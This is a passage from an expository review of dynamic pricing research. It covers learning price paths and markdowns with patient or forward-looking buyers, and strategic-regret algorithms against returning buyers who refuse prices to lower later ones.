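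This depends on customers claiming the refunds they are owed. If fewer than half of the high-value buyers do, the cut to $1 becomes profitable. Long guarantees are also expensive to administer, and a 30-day guarantee doesn't protect a customer against a sale in the sixth week.

For a shop that often changes its prices and sells to window buyers, a price guarantee wouldn't recover the revenue lost to price drops, because each customer would still end up paying the lowest price in her window. But a customer who finds today's price acceptable could buy at once and collect any difference later, so the shop would no longer record her as a refusal.

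## Learning a price path: cycles and markdowns

To find the best price path, a seller must know how many buyers hold each value and how long those buyers will wait. A seller that starts without this information must learn it from its sales, while its prices affect who waits. Feldman and colleagues, and later Koren and colleagues, avoid much of this difficulty by competing only with the best fixed price. Several other papers aim for the best path, mostly by assuming that buyers are more predictable than in the worst case.

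### A price sequence for each buyer

In *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers*, Mashiah, Attias and Mansour give each buyer her own sequence of prices, starting on the day she arrives. Her type, drawn i.i.d., consists of her value and her patience w, the number of days on which she can buy, including the day she arrives. The seller commits to a pricing strategy and buyers then best-respond, so this is a Stackelberg game.

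In the earlier example, falling prices earned 2/3 per buyer and the best fixed price earned 4/9. A random sequence of prices can earn even more. Suppose three types of buyer are equally common. The first type values the item at $9 and can buy on either of two days, the second values it at $6 and can buy only on the first day, and the third values it at $3 and can buy on either day.

| Price on day 1, then day 2 | $9 buyer pays | $6 buyer pays | $3 buyer pays | Total |
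|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6, then $6 | $6 | $6 | nothing | $12 |
| $6, then $3 | $3 | $6 | $3 | $12 |
| $6, then $3 one time in three, otherwise $9 | $6 | $6 | $1 on average | $13 |

No predictable price sequence earns more than $12. If the seller always discounts on day 2, the $9 buyer waits for the discount too, so the seller gains $3 from the $3 buyer and loses $3 on the $9 buyer. If the discount comes only one time in three, waiting is worth $2 on average to the $9 buyer, so she buys at once and gains $3. The $3 buyer has nothing to lose and waits anyway. The seller could raise the chance of a discount to just under one half before the $9 buyer would prefer to wait, which would bring average revenue to almost $13.50.

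Random prices can also cost the seller money, because buyers see each price before deciding whether to wait for the next. The buyer described earlier, who has value 1 and sees two uniformly random prices, therefore pays only 3/8 on average. Mashiah and colleagues contrast this with the "FedEx problem", in which a customer chooses a delivery date before any price is drawn. The same buyer would then pay 1/2 on average, because she could not see a high price and wait for the next one.

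### Why the best predictable sequence never rises

Suppose the price in a predictable sequence rises on day 5. Every buyer still present on day 5 was also there on day 4, when the price was lower, so nobody buys at the higher price. Lowering the day-5 price to the day-4 price changes nothing. The seller can remove every rise this way, so some sequence that never rises is at least as good as any other.

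This argument holds only if each buyer starts at the beginning of the sequence. With one public price per day, a buyer who arrives on day 5 has missed the day-4 price and may well pay more. That is why a public price path can jump back up at the end of a cycle.

When prices never rise and delay costs her nothing, a buyer with patience w can wait until day w, her last. The price on day 3 therefore matters only to buyers with a patience of exactly three days, and revenue per buyer is

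Σ p_w × Pr(patience is w and value is at least p_w), added up over all w.

The seller has one demand curve for each length of patience, linked only by the rule that prices can't rise. With ten possible values and seven days, there are ten million price sequences, but the paper's method finds the best one in about 700 steps. For random sequences, the known method's computing time grows exponentially with patience, because a buyer's decision each day depends on the odds for all later days.

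### Learning from buyers' types

Mashiah and colleagues assume that the seller learns each buyer's type once her visit is over, whether or not she bought. Learning is then simple:

1. Keep a list of the types seen so far.
2. When the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th and so on buyer arrives, work out which sequence would have earned the most from the buyers on the list.
3. Use that sequence until the next recalculation.

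The seller recalculates about twenty times in the course of a million buyers. It never posts a price just to learn from it, since every price would give it the same information.

After m buyers, the chosen sequence earns about √(w/m) less per buyer than the best one, where w is now the longest patience of any buyer. Adding this up over T buyers gives regret of order √(Tw). Against the best random sequence, the bound is of order T^(2/3) × w^(4/3), because the seller has to estimate the whole distribution of types on a grid of values, and a finer grid has more frequencies to estimate. If buyers have only a small number V of possible values, this bound improves to order √(TVw).

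The table gives these rates for a million buyers and a top price of $1, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column gives the rate from Feldman and colleagues, who allow arbitrary buyers and use a lower benchmark.

| Longest patience, in days | Against the best predictable sequence | Against the best random sequence | Against the best fixed price, arbitrary buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
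| 7 | 2,600 | 134,000 | 18,000 |
| 30 | 5,500 | 932,000 | 31,000 |

The seller could earn at most $1,000,000, so with a month of patience the bound for random sequences guarantees almost nothing. Mashiah and colleagues leave open whether a √T rate is possible in that case.

### Why this is faster than the worst case

Part of the advantage comes from the i.i.d. types. Revenue from a given price then doesn't drift over time, so the seller can compare prices in a few long trials and avoid the many costly price drops of the worst case.

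The rest comes from seeing buyers' types, which matters more on a continuum of prices. If every buyer has a patience of one day, the problem becomes Kleinberg and Leighton's, with i.i.d. values and no waiting. A seller who sees only sales then cannot guarantee regret below order T^(2/3) unless demand is well behaved. Mashiah and colleagues get √T in the same market because their seller also sees what each buyer would have paid. A seller who sees only sales therefore can't match √T in general, and the paper leaves the best rate for that seller open.

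Few shops can see a buyer's type, meaning her value for the product and how long she is willing to wait. When the price falls over several days, a purchase on the third day suggests that the buyer's patience was three days and proves that her value was at least the price. A visitor who never buys reveals neither her value nor her patience. A delivery firm that charges less for slower shipping learns the customer's deadline, but not the most she would have paid.

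### Learning a public cycle from total sales

Ordinary shops post one price for everybody and count the day's sales. *Online Learning and Optimization of (Some) Cyclic Pricing Policies* (Zhang and Jasin, 2022) studies a seller with this more limited information. The seller faces patient buyers and has to learn the joint distribution of their value and patience from total sales in each period.

Total sales can reveal customers' patience. For example, suppose 100 people visit a shop each day. Of these, 30 value the product at $10, 40 value it at $7, and the rest won't pay $7.

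| Repeated prices | Sales on each $10 day | Sales on each $7 day | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | none | 70 | $490 |
| $10, $7 | 30 | 106 | $521 |
| $10, $10, $7 | 30 | 126 | $494 |

At a steady $7, the shop sells 70 units a day. In the two-day cycle it sells 36 more on the $7 day, to people who arrived the day before. So 36 of the 40 people with a value of $7, or 90%, can wait at least one day. The three-day cycle adds another 20 sales, so half of the 40 can wait at least two days. The shop can measure longer waits by keeping the price high for more days.

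A whole cycle is the natural unit for such trials, because sales on any one day depend on how many people the previous prices left waiting. Each repetition of a cycle starts afresh after the lowest price, so its revenue can serve as one measurement of that cycle. If the shop switches from a cycle that stopped at $7 to one that goes down to $4, some people with a value of $4 may still be waiting from before, and their purchases will inflate the first run's revenue. The shop can discard that run.

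A seller cannot try every cycle, since ten prices allow more than a million falling cycles of 15 days. But many cycles share parts, so measuring how many people will wait two days for a drop from $10 to $7 helps to predict the revenue of every cycle that contains that drop. Zhang and Jasin combine dynamic programming, which builds a good cycle out of such parts, with upper confidence bounds. Their algorithm raises each estimate by a margin that is larger when data are scarce, then chooses a cycle as if the raised estimates were true. This leads the seller to try cycles it knows little about. The margin shrinks as data come in, and the seller moves on if the cycle's revenue turns out to be low.

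One of Zhang and Jasin's two algorithms learns the best falling cycle. The other covers a wider class that includes nested cycles, in which prices fall and recover more than once before the cycle ends. They prove that both algorithms approach the best policy of their class at a near-optimal rate. Regret can't in general grow more slowly than √T, because that limit already applies to markets where nobody waits, which are a special case. In their simulations, the algorithms did much better than methods that ignore waiting, and better than estimating demand first and optimizing afterwards, which explores too little. Filling the gaps between measured prices by interpolation or least squares improved the results further.

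### Markdowns that a seller can't take back

Fashion and electronics companies often introduce a product at a high price, lower it in steps called markdowns, and rarely raise it again. Chen (2020), in *Essays on Revenue Management*, mentions two reasons: customers could buy cheaply and resell after a price increase, and an increase can bring complaints and bad publicity. If a company can only lower its price, it can't return to a higher price after testing a low one.

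Suppose a seller can lower its price but never raise it. Each week 100 new customers arrive, none of them willing to wait, and the most they will pay is spread evenly between $0 and $10. The best price is $5, which earns $250 a week. A seller who doesn't know this and tests $8 and then $7 earns $160 and then $210, and can still go down to $5 afterwards. A seller who tests $3 earns $210 that week and every week after.

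Low prices also use up customers. *From Stream to Pool* (2023) studies a market where this is the main difficulty. A fixed pool of n customers look at the price at random times, buy when it is at or below their value, and then leave. If the pool contains 30 people with a value of $10 and 40 with a value of $7, a price of $10 followed by $7 sells 30 units and then 40. The seller might conclude that $7 attracts 40 people, when it would have attracted 70 at the start. A seller with k prices who corrects for this can learn demand and then set prices accordingly, with regret of order k × n^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. For three prices and 10,000 customers, that is about 3,000 times the top price, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

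In *Markdown Policies for Demand Learning with Forward-Looking Customers*, Birge, Chen and Keskin (2025) add customers who look ahead. The seller assigns a probability to each of several candidate markets, which differ in their distribution of values, pattern of arrivals and mix of patience. Some customers are myopic and consider only today's price. The others forecast later prices and then buy, wait or give up. For example, suppose the price is $8, a customer expects $7 next week, and her discount factor is 0.5. She buys if her value is at least $9, waits if it is between $7 and $9, and leaves for good if it is below $7. A customer with a value of $6.50 would therefore be gone even if the price later dropped to $6.

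They advise sellers to collect information carefully and preserve the size of the market in the early weeks. Under the resulting policies, the seller learns first, then follows the best markdown path for the most likely market. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Old Navy Could Have Avoided a Plus-Size Mess* (2022), the learning phase might be the first two or three weeks of a season, with prices high enough to bring in revenue while the seller watches who buys. Birge suggests comparing these sales with those around past markdowns to estimate the share of customers who are waiting.

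The magazine's example doesn't fit the slogan "don't cut too early" well. Old Navy, an American clothing chain, extended its range of women's sizes in 2021 and soon had to sell off much of the stock at steep discounts. Birge thinks the chain might have detected the weak demand sooner from early sales data, in which case it should have cut prices earlier. A seller uses the learning phase to find out which situation it is in before making a cut it can't reverse.

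### What customers remember

The profit a seller loses during the learning phase depends on how customers form their forecasts. Chen's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the markdown paper, compares the seller's profit with that of a seller who knows the market from the start, as the season and the number of customers grow together.

| How customers forecast prices | Profit lost to not knowing demand |
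|---|---|
| From the whole price history, in the worst case | Grows in proportion to the market |
| From the whole price history, if small price changes shift forecasts only slightly | Can grow more slowly than the market |
| From recent prices only | Grows like the logarithm of the market |
| From the seller's own policy, which it announces and keeps to | Grows like the logarithm of the market |

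The logarithm comes from the finite list of candidate markets. If each batch of sales halves the chance of picking the wrong candidate, twenty batches cut that chance to about one in a million, and doubling the size of the market requires only one more batch. Learning would be slower with a continuum of possible demand curves.

Proportional losses occur when customers never forget a test. For example, if a seller tries a steep price cut in week two, everyone who arrives afterwards expects more steep cuts and waits for them. Even if the seller now knows demand exactly, it can no longer follow the price path that would have been best. An announced policy prevents this because customers know the cut was a test. The seller commits to a rule for learning, but later prices can still depend on what it learns.

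Waiting customers can even reduce the revenue a seller loses while learning demand. If the price is too high, myopic customers leave for good, but customers who wait can still buy when the seller lowers it. Chen proves that, under certain conditions, the loss from not knowing demand shrinks to zero when customers are extremely forward-looking, whereas with myopic customers it grows at least logarithmically. This loss is measured against an informed seller facing the same customers. A smaller loss therefore doesn't mean that the seller earns more in total, since waiting customers also pay less.

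*Revenue-Maximizing Mechanisms with Strategic Customers and Unknown, Markovian Demand* likewise finds that a seller with limited stock can benefit from customers who time their purchases, even if it has to use past arrivals to predict how many more customers will come. The best scheme needs personalized prices, but the paper also offers a simpler one in which the seller learns first and sells later.

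Falling prices have another advantage when customers compare a price with earlier ones, even if nobody waits for a lower price. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024), a markdown policy is close to optimal whatever the model's parameters are, because customers who remember a high price see a later, lower one as a bargain.

### When responding to sales backfires

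A seller that adjusts its price to early sales gives customers a reason to delay buying. *Responsive pricing of fashion products* (Aviv, Wei and Zhang, 2019) studies the pricing of a seasonal product that customers would rather have early. It compares a retailer that learns the size of the market from its first sales and changes its price in response with one that fixes its price in advance and so learns nothing.

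Learning helps the responsive retailer when customers are myopic. When all customers look ahead, the gain from responsive pricing tends to shrink as the scope for learning increases. The fixed price also does better by comparison as the share of forward-looking customers rises. One cause is what Aviv and colleagues call information shaping, in which customers influence the seller's beliefs about the market by buying or waiting, as Aviv explained in a talk listed in MIT Operations Research Center's *Fall 2012 Seminar Series* (2012). Waiting misleads Mohammadi's florist in the same way, but here customers anticipate the effect when they decide whether to buy or wait.

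The drawback of a fixed price is that the retailer can't charge eager customers more than reluctant ones. Aviv and colleagues also consider a retailer that can restock quickly during the season. Quick restocking is especially valuable when customers look ahead, because it acts as an implicit threat that encourages them to buy early at a premium rather than wait for end-of-season discounts.

Price guarantees also change the value of learning. *Dynamic pricing strategies towards strategic consumers under demand learning* (Tang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) models a seller with limited stock and two selling stages. With a guarantee, learning helps when the seller's first estimate of the market is poor and very uncertain, but reduces revenue when the seller is already fairly sure. Without a guarantee, learning brings only marginal benefits, and only if the first estimate is accurate or too high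 and the seller is fairly certain of it.

The seller can also learn more slowly than the data allow. *Bayesian dynamic learning and pricing with strategic customers* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) considers a single customer who buys repeatedly from the same seller, knows its pricing policy, and is one of two possible types. If the seller updates the probabilities of the two types after each visit and charges the price that looks best, the customer can refuse a price in order to look like the type who pays less. The seller may then never find out which type she is, and its regret can grow in proportion to time.

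They repair the policy by updating only with a certain probability in each period, or by updating at fixed intervals and applying the result one interval later. A customer who refuses still gives up a purchase today, but her refusal may not affect her next prices at all, or may affect them only much later. With either change, the seller identifies her type exponentially fast, and its total regret stays below a constant however long the seller and customer trade. This constant bound depends on there being only two customer types.

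### Reinforcement learning in simulated shops

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and reward, seems suited to price paths because it accounts for how today's action affects tomorrow. Some versions need no model of demand and learn from many simulated seasons what each action is worth in each situation, or which action to take. Recent studies have applied them to goods that spoil, to several products at once and to customers who remember past prices. Much of this work assumes that customers don't wait for a lower price.

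Mohammadi gives some idea of how much data such learners need. Tabular Q-learning estimates a separate value for every action in every situation, here defined by the number of bouquets and periods left. In a strong market, with no customers waiting, it earned 9% less than a fully informed seller after 500 simulated seasons. Mohammadi's own agent is given the form of the demand model and learns only its unknown parameters. Its losses over 500 seasons in weak markets totaled 12% to 23% of one season's revenue.

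How often the agent drew a new candidate market also mattered. Drawing one every period gave an average total regret of $33.60 over 500 seasons, compared with $109.40 for one draw per season and $74.00 for a seller that always acted on its best estimate. In the strong market, however, always acting on the best estimate lost only $11, compared with $25 for drawing every period.

All these figures come from one simulated florist whose customers follow the assumed model. If each of the florist's seasons lasts a week, 500 of them take almost ten years. Rawat argues that pricing systems in general are useful in practice when they exploit structure that a generic bandit does not use, such as price sensitivities shared by many products.

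## A returning buyer who refuses prices to lower later ones

A returning buyer meets the same seller in many rounds, and if the seller is learning, her answers affect the prices she sees later. She can refuse a price she would be willing to pay, so that the seller thinks she values the product less and charges her less from then on. Window buyers cannot do this, because they choose among prices that are already public. A seller who meets a new buyer in each round doesn't face this problem either, since no buyer would give up a purchase to lower the price for a stranger.

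Online advertising is the usual example. When somebody opens a web page, an ad exchange auctions the ad space, and the same advertiser may buy thousands of these spaces in a day. Many of the auctions attract only one bidder, so the reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, works like a posted price. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, start from this market and cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky that found strategic bidding in search advertising auctions.

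### Defeating a seller who halves the interval

Suppose a seller offers one item in each of 1,000 rounds to a buyer who values every item at $1. The seller knows only that her value is between $0 and $1, and it searches by halving that range, starting with a price of 50 cents. If she buys, it concludes that her value is at least 50 cents and posts 75 cents. If she refuses, it concludes that her value is below 50 cents and posts 25 cents.

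An honest buyer accepts every price, so the price climbs to 75 cents, 87.5 cents and so on towards $1, and she ends up with almost nothing. A buyer who understands the method refuses the first few prices and then accepts everything.

| Refusals at the start | Price approached afterwards | Seller's total revenue | Buyer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $999 | $1 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $499 | $500 |
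| 5 | $0.031 | $31 | $964 |
| 9 | $0.002 | $1.93 | $989 |

Each time the buyer refuses a price she would have paid, the price halves permanently. By doing this nine times, she gives up nine items and reduces the seller's revenue from $999 to less than $2. A tenth refusal would lose her slightly more than it saved.

Switching to EXP3 would not help. If the buyer accepts only prices of a cent or less, EXP3 learns that higher prices earn nothing and ends up charging about a cent. Its ordinary regret is low because a cent was the best fixed price given how she behaved. Its policy regret is equally low because her rule doesn't depend on the seller's past prices.

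### Strategic regret

Amin and colleagues therefore changed the benchmark. In their model, the seller announces its algorithm, and the buyer picks the strategy that gives her the most over all T rounds. Strategic regret is the revenue the seller would earn by posting the best fixed price to a truthful buyer, who accepts every price up to her value, minus the seller's actual revenue. If her value is always v, the benchmark is T × v. The seller who earned $1.93 in the example has a strategic regret of $998.07.

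The truthful buyer is a reasonable benchmark because a seller could make a buyer act truthfully. If the seller posted 99 cents in every round no matter what she did, refusing would gain her nothing, and she would pay. But a seller who doesn't know her value doesn't know to keep the price at 99 cents.

The seller's revenue depends on how patient the buyer is. She discounts later gains by a factor of γ per round, whereas the seller values a dollar the same in every round. Amin and colleagues call the sum of her discount factors her horizon, T_γ. When there are many rounds, it is about 1/(1 − γ), or about 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A buyer who doesn't discount has a horizon of T, the same as the seller's.

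They argue that advertisers are less patient than the websites that sell to them. An advertiser wants to reach people who looked at its product a few hours ago, and an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the release.

### Why an equally patient buyer can't be exploited

If a buyer is as patient as the seller, her value stays fixed, and the seller knows the distribution it came from, then the seller gains nothing by learning that value. No pricing policy that responds to her answers can earn more, on average, than posting the best single-round price every time. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this the No Learning Theorem.

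In the paper's example, a buyer's value is equally likely to be $8, $35 or $96. A constant price of $96 earns $32 per round on average, and a constant $35 earns $23.33. Suppose there are two rounds, and the seller wants to charge the $96 buyer a high price and then offer $35 to anyone who refused. The $96 buyer can refuse too and gain $61 in the second round. To stop her, the seller must leave her at least $61 in total, so it can collect at most $131 from her over the two rounds. It also gets $35 from the $35 buyer. The average is at most $27.67 per round, which the seller could earn without any learning by posting $96 in one round and $35 in the other.

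To prove the theorem in general, turn the whole relationship into a single sale, as Amin and colleagues do for their own lower bound:

1. Ask the buyer for her value.
2. Work out how a buyer with that value would have played all T rounds against the seller's policy.
3. Pick one of the T rounds at random and give her the outcome of that round, either the item at that round's price or nothing.

Her expected gain from the sale is 1/T of what the same play would earn her over T rounds. Her own best play earns her at least as much as playing like a buyer with some other value, so she has no reason to lie about her value in step 1. The seller's expected revenue is likewise 1/T of what the policy earns. By Myerson's result, which Mashiah and colleagues use in the same way for patient customers, no truthful single sale earns more than the best posted price, so the policy can't earn more than T times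 what that price earns in one sale. The argument still works if both sides discount the future at the same rate, provided the random draw in step 3 favors early rounds in proportion to the discount.

If the seller drew prices at random, regardless of the buyer's answers, she would answer honestly and the seller would soon know her value almost exactly. But it could never use that knowledge to set her prices, because she stops answering honestly once she knows that it will.

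Linear strategic regret follows. Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $1. The best posted price is 50 cents, which earns an average of 25 cents per round, but the average value is 50 cents. Any pricing strategy therefore falls at least 25 cents per round short of the benchmark, averaged over values, so for some value the shortfall is at least that large.

Against a buyer who discounts, Amin and colleagues prove that strategic regret is at least T_γ/12 for some value. Roughly, she cares only about the next T_γ rounds, and in that time the seller can't exploit her any more than it could a buyer as patient as itself. When γ is constant, the bound no longer grows with T, so it does not rule out a seller who learns. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) notes that the seller can profit from the difference in patience even without learning. A buyer with γ = 0.9 would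 accept $1 today in exchange for a promise to pay $2.80 in ten rounds. Zuo rules out such loans by letting the buyer leave at any time.

### Cutting the price slowly

A buyer's impatience doesn't protect a careless seller. With γ = 0.9, the buyer in the halving example does best to refuse the first three prices, after which she never pays more than 12.5 cents. Even one refusal benefits her whenever γ is above 1/2. The seller has to increase what a buyer loses by lying, and it can do this in several ways.

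Amin and colleagues' first algorithm, Monotone, starts at the highest possible price, lowers it slightly after each refusal, and keeps the first price the buyer accepts for all remaining rounds. Each lie therefore lowers the price very little, by about 0.1% when there are a million rounds.

A buyer who refuses a price p gives up v − p in the current round, where v is her value for the item, but she lowers the price in every later round. That reduction is worth γ/(1 − γ) times the size of the cut, so she accepts once v − p exceeds it. Wu and colleagues' forward-looking buyers use the same factor, γ/(1 − γ), when they decide whether to wait for a discount. With γ = 0.9 and a value of $1, the returning buyer refuses for nine rounds, until the price is about 0.9 cents below her value. Over a million rounds, that costs the seller about $9,000.

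The algorithm's regret is at most of order T_γ√T, which comes to about $40,000 in this case. The seller doesn't need to know γ to run the algorithm. But if γ is 0.999, the bound exceeds the total available revenue.

*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) shows that any method that only lowers the price until the first acceptance has regret of at least about √T/4 for some buyer value, even if the buyer is honest. Small cuts lead to many refusals before the price reaches a low value, and large cuts can take the price well below what the buyer would have paid.

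### Repeating a refused price

Mohri and Muñoz Medina add a penalty for refusals to Kleinberg and Leighton's fast search for a common value, which raises the price in small steps from below. After a refusal, the seller posts the same price again, for r rounds in all, before moving to lower prices.

A buyer who lies by refusing a price below her value now has to go without the item for r rounds before she benefits. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the seller uses r = 114, which is about the best choice for a million rounds. Everything she could gain after 114 refusals is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her today, so she lies only if the price is within about a hundredth of a cent of her value.

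The penalty also applies to honest buyers, who refuse because the price is too high. The seller can't tell the two apart, so it loses up to 114 sales each time its search overshoots. This happens at most six times over a million rounds, because the search is fast. The bound on both kinds of loss together is about $750, compared with $40,000 for Monotone.

With γ = 0.99, the seller needs about 1,200 repetitions, and the bound rises to about $7,800. For γ above 1/2, regret is of order T_γ × log T × log log T. For γ of 1/2 or less, a single refusal is a large enough penalty, and regret is of order log log T, the same as for honest buyers.

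The seller needs to know an upper limit on γ to choose the best r. In simulations, Mohri and Muñoz Medina also tried setting r to log T, and regret was still far lower than with Monotone. However, their simulated buyers could lie only by imitating a buyer with a lower value, while the theory allows a wider range of lies.

Like Coase's seller of durable goods, this seller must be able to commit, in this case to the penalty for refusing. After 20 refusals it would be tempted to try a lower price, and if the buyer expects it to do so, the penalty no longer deters her from refusing.

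### Going back to refused prices

The right number of repetitions also depends on T, and an ad exchange doesn't know how long an advertiser will keep buying. In *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, Drutsa (2017) calls an algorithm consistent if it never goes below a price the buyer has accepted or above one she has refused, as in the halving search. He shows that a consistent algorithm that doesn't use T has linear strategic regret, even with penalty rounds.

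For any fixed penalty, the buyer gains by refusing a price that is below their value by some small constant amount. A consistent seller never goes back above the refused price, so it loses at least that amount in every later round. A seller who knows T can avoid this by using a longer penalty for larger T, which makes the gap small enough that the total loss over T rounds is negligible.

Drutsa's algorithm PRRFES may return to a price the buyer refused, and even go higher, but it never posts less than she has already accepted. A false refusal therefore lowers her price only for a while. Strategic regret grows like log log T for a buyer with a constant γ. Kleinberg and Leighton proved that no seller who posts prices can do better, even against an honest buyer.

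Drutsa acknowledges that a price that falls after a refusal and later comes back may confuse buyers. So he also looked for a method whose prices stay on the expected side of earlier answers, but which may repeat a price several times before drawing a conclusion. When T is unknown, two price cuts are enough to give such a method linear regret. He found an algorithm that never cuts its price and, under mild conditions on how buyers discount, again has regret of order log log T.

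### Reacting late, and offering two options

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, delay the seller's reaction to the buyer's answers. If the seller ignores each answer for the next 66 rounds, a buyer with γ = 0.9 gains less than a cent in today's money from any lie. She therefore lies only when the price is very close to her value, and the seller uses a learning method that tolerates errors of that size. The approach applies to other problems, such as guarding targets against an attacker who also plans ahead.

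Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2026), in *From Confounding to Learning*, use the same idea for a platform that charges a service fee on each transaction. The platform revises its fee policy only about log T times, so a buyer who understates her demand must wait a long time to benefit. Regret is of order √T or lower, depending on how much supply varies, and grows polynomially with 1/(1 − γ).

Zuo replaces posted prices with a choice between two options. With a posted price, every refusal loses a whole sale, which is why regret can't stay below log log T. In Zuo's method, the seller loses little whichever option the buyer picks. Suppose the seller knows her value is between 60 and 70 cents. She can buy the item for 60.5 cents or pay 54 cents for a 90% chance of getting it. She prefers the certain purchase if her value is above 65 cents and the gamble if it is below, so the seller learns which half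 of the interval to search next.

The seller repeats the same two options for many rounds and never sells to the buyer again if she changes her answer. To mislead the seller, she must pick the worse option every time. The intervals for the next phase overlap slightly around 65 cents, so a buyer who is almost indifferent can choose either option without causing an error. The total regret is of order T_γ, and Zuo proves that no menu can improve on this rate. For a constant γ, the regret doesn't grow with T.

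The table compares the growth rates for a million rounds and a top price of $1. It uses base-2 logarithms and leaves out constants, so the figures are useful only for comparing methods.

| Seller's method | Strategic regret grows like | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the price slowly (Amin and colleagues) | T_γ √T | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Repeat a refused price (Mohri and Muñoz Medina) | T_γ log T log log T | 860 | 8,600 | 86,000 |
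| Go back to refused prices (Drutsa) | T_γ log T_γ log log T | 140 | 2,900 | 43,000 |
| React late (Haghtalab and colleagues) | log T + T_γ log T_γ | 53 | 680 | 10,000 |
| Offer two options (Zuo) | T_γ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lower limit for any seller | T_γ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

All of these methods become useless as γ approaches 1, in line with the No Learning Theorem. They also require the buyer's value to stay the same. An advertiser's value probably varies from one ad space to the next, and Amin and colleagues have a second algorithm for values drawn independently in each round. It runs in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, the seller tries every price on a list many times, then charges the best one for the rest of the phase.

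The trials must be long enough to measure demand and to deter a buyer from distorting them, since doing so means giving up good purchases throughout. If T_γ is about T^(1/4), or 32 for a million rounds, regret grows like √T, ignoring logarithms. The bound is much weaker than the √T rate suggests because it contains a term that grows like 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the difference in revenue between the best price and the next best. With a gap of 10 cents, that term alone is about 1.9 million before constants, which is more than the seller could earn in a million rounds.

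### Where learning does pay

Pricing is one example of a leader-follower game, in which the leader commits to a policy and the follower responds. Other examples are a patrol planning routes while a smuggler watches, and a city setting tolls for drivers who choose among its roads. Albert and colleagues find that the No Learning Theorem usually doesn't hold in such games when leader and follower are equally patient.

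It fails even in a small variation on pricing. The buyer's value is still $8, $35 or $96, but the seller can charge only $22, $40 or $61. In a single round, the seller does best by charging $22 with probability 2/3 and $61 otherwise, and having the buyer decide before she sees the price. The average price is $35, so buyers with values of $35 and $96 accept, and the seller earns $23.33. With two rounds, the seller can do better by charging $61 first and switching to the $35 average only if the buyer refuses. The $96 buyer gains $70 by accepting $61 twice and $61 by refusing it and then accepting the $35 average, so she accepts $61 both times. The seller earns $26.17 per round, 12% more than without learning. It would earn still more by charging $96 every round, if that price were allowed.

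Albert and colleagues give a general condition under which learning is certain to help if the game lasts long enough. When the leader plays its best fixed strategy, a group of followers must respond in ways that nobody outside the group does, and the leader must have a different best strategy for that group alone. The leader then plays the fixed strategy until the last round, when it switches only for followers who have responded as the group does in every earlier round. Anyone else who wanted the better treatment would have had to act against her own interest in all of those rounds. Pricing doesn't meet the condition, because there is always a buyer whose value equals the best price and who is indifferent between buying and refusing.

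They then drew payoffs at random and counted how many games met the condition.

| Possible types of follower | 5 follower actions | 10 follower actions | 15 follower actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| 3 | 53 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| 5 | 71 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

These games have five leader actions. Albert and colleagues prove that the share of games that fail the condition approaches zero as the number of types grows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may also help in some games that fail it.

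The gain can be very small. The strategy in the proof gains something only in the final round, so the guaranteed gain per round approaches zero as the game gets longer. Payoffs drawn at random also lack the central conflict in pricing, which is that every buyer would like to pass for one with a lower value. The finding is a good reason not to assume that learning is futile in other games, but it doesn't help a seller who faces an equally patient buyer.

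### Buyers who disguise themselves

When a seller sets individual prices, customers can also misrepresent themselves. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, mention a finding that Home Depot treated Android users differently in its online prices, which shoppers could get around with a browser plug-in that hides their device. The buyers in their model alter the details that the seller uses to estimate their value, at a cost that rises with the size of the change, rather than refusing prices to change later ones.

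Suppose the seller scores each customer's income, and each point adds $1 to her price. Understating her income by d points costs her $d²/2 in time and effort. Once she has hidden d points, hiding more costs her d dollars per point and saves $1 per point, so she stops at one point. If every customer does the same, the seller can add one point back to each score.

Such a correction lowers regret from order T to order √T, the best possible rate. To learn how customers' true details relate to value, the seller first posts random prices that don't depend on those details, so customers have no reason to disguise them. Once the correction is in place, customers gain nothing from the disguise, but anyone who dropped it would look a point richer than she is, so everyone keeps making the effort.

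Liu and Sun (2025), in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, instead try to remove the reason for the disguise. Their buyers belong to one of two groups and can pretend, at a fixed cost, to belong to the other. If the disguise costs $5 and the seller keeps the two groups' prices within $4 of each other, no buyer gains by pretending. This works only if buyers know the gap is small, and in the model they learn it from published records, such as the loan data that American mortgage lenders must disclose. Regret is of order √T plus a term for buyers' mistakes about the gap. In a test on mortgage data, the policy's regret was on average 31% lower than a benchmark policy's.

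Sellers can verify some details about customers but not others. A car insurer, for example, can check an applicant's claims history but may have to take her word for her mileage. In *SALE* (Zou, Li and Zheng, 2026), the seller uses verified details to narrow the range of random prices it shows each customer while it is learning, which reduces the cost of the trials. It doesn't use self-reported details at that stage, so customers report them honestly. When it later uses them to set prices, it corrects for the misreporting it expects. Regret grows more slowly than T, even when the seller has hundreds of details about each customer and doesn't know how values vary among customers with the same details.

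### Buyers who run a learning algorithm

Advertisers often leave their bidding to software, which may learn from experience which bids are profitable. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, study a seller who faces such a buyer, a setting in which the buyer rather than the seller is at risk. The buyer's value is drawn anew each round, and her algorithm has low ordinary regret.

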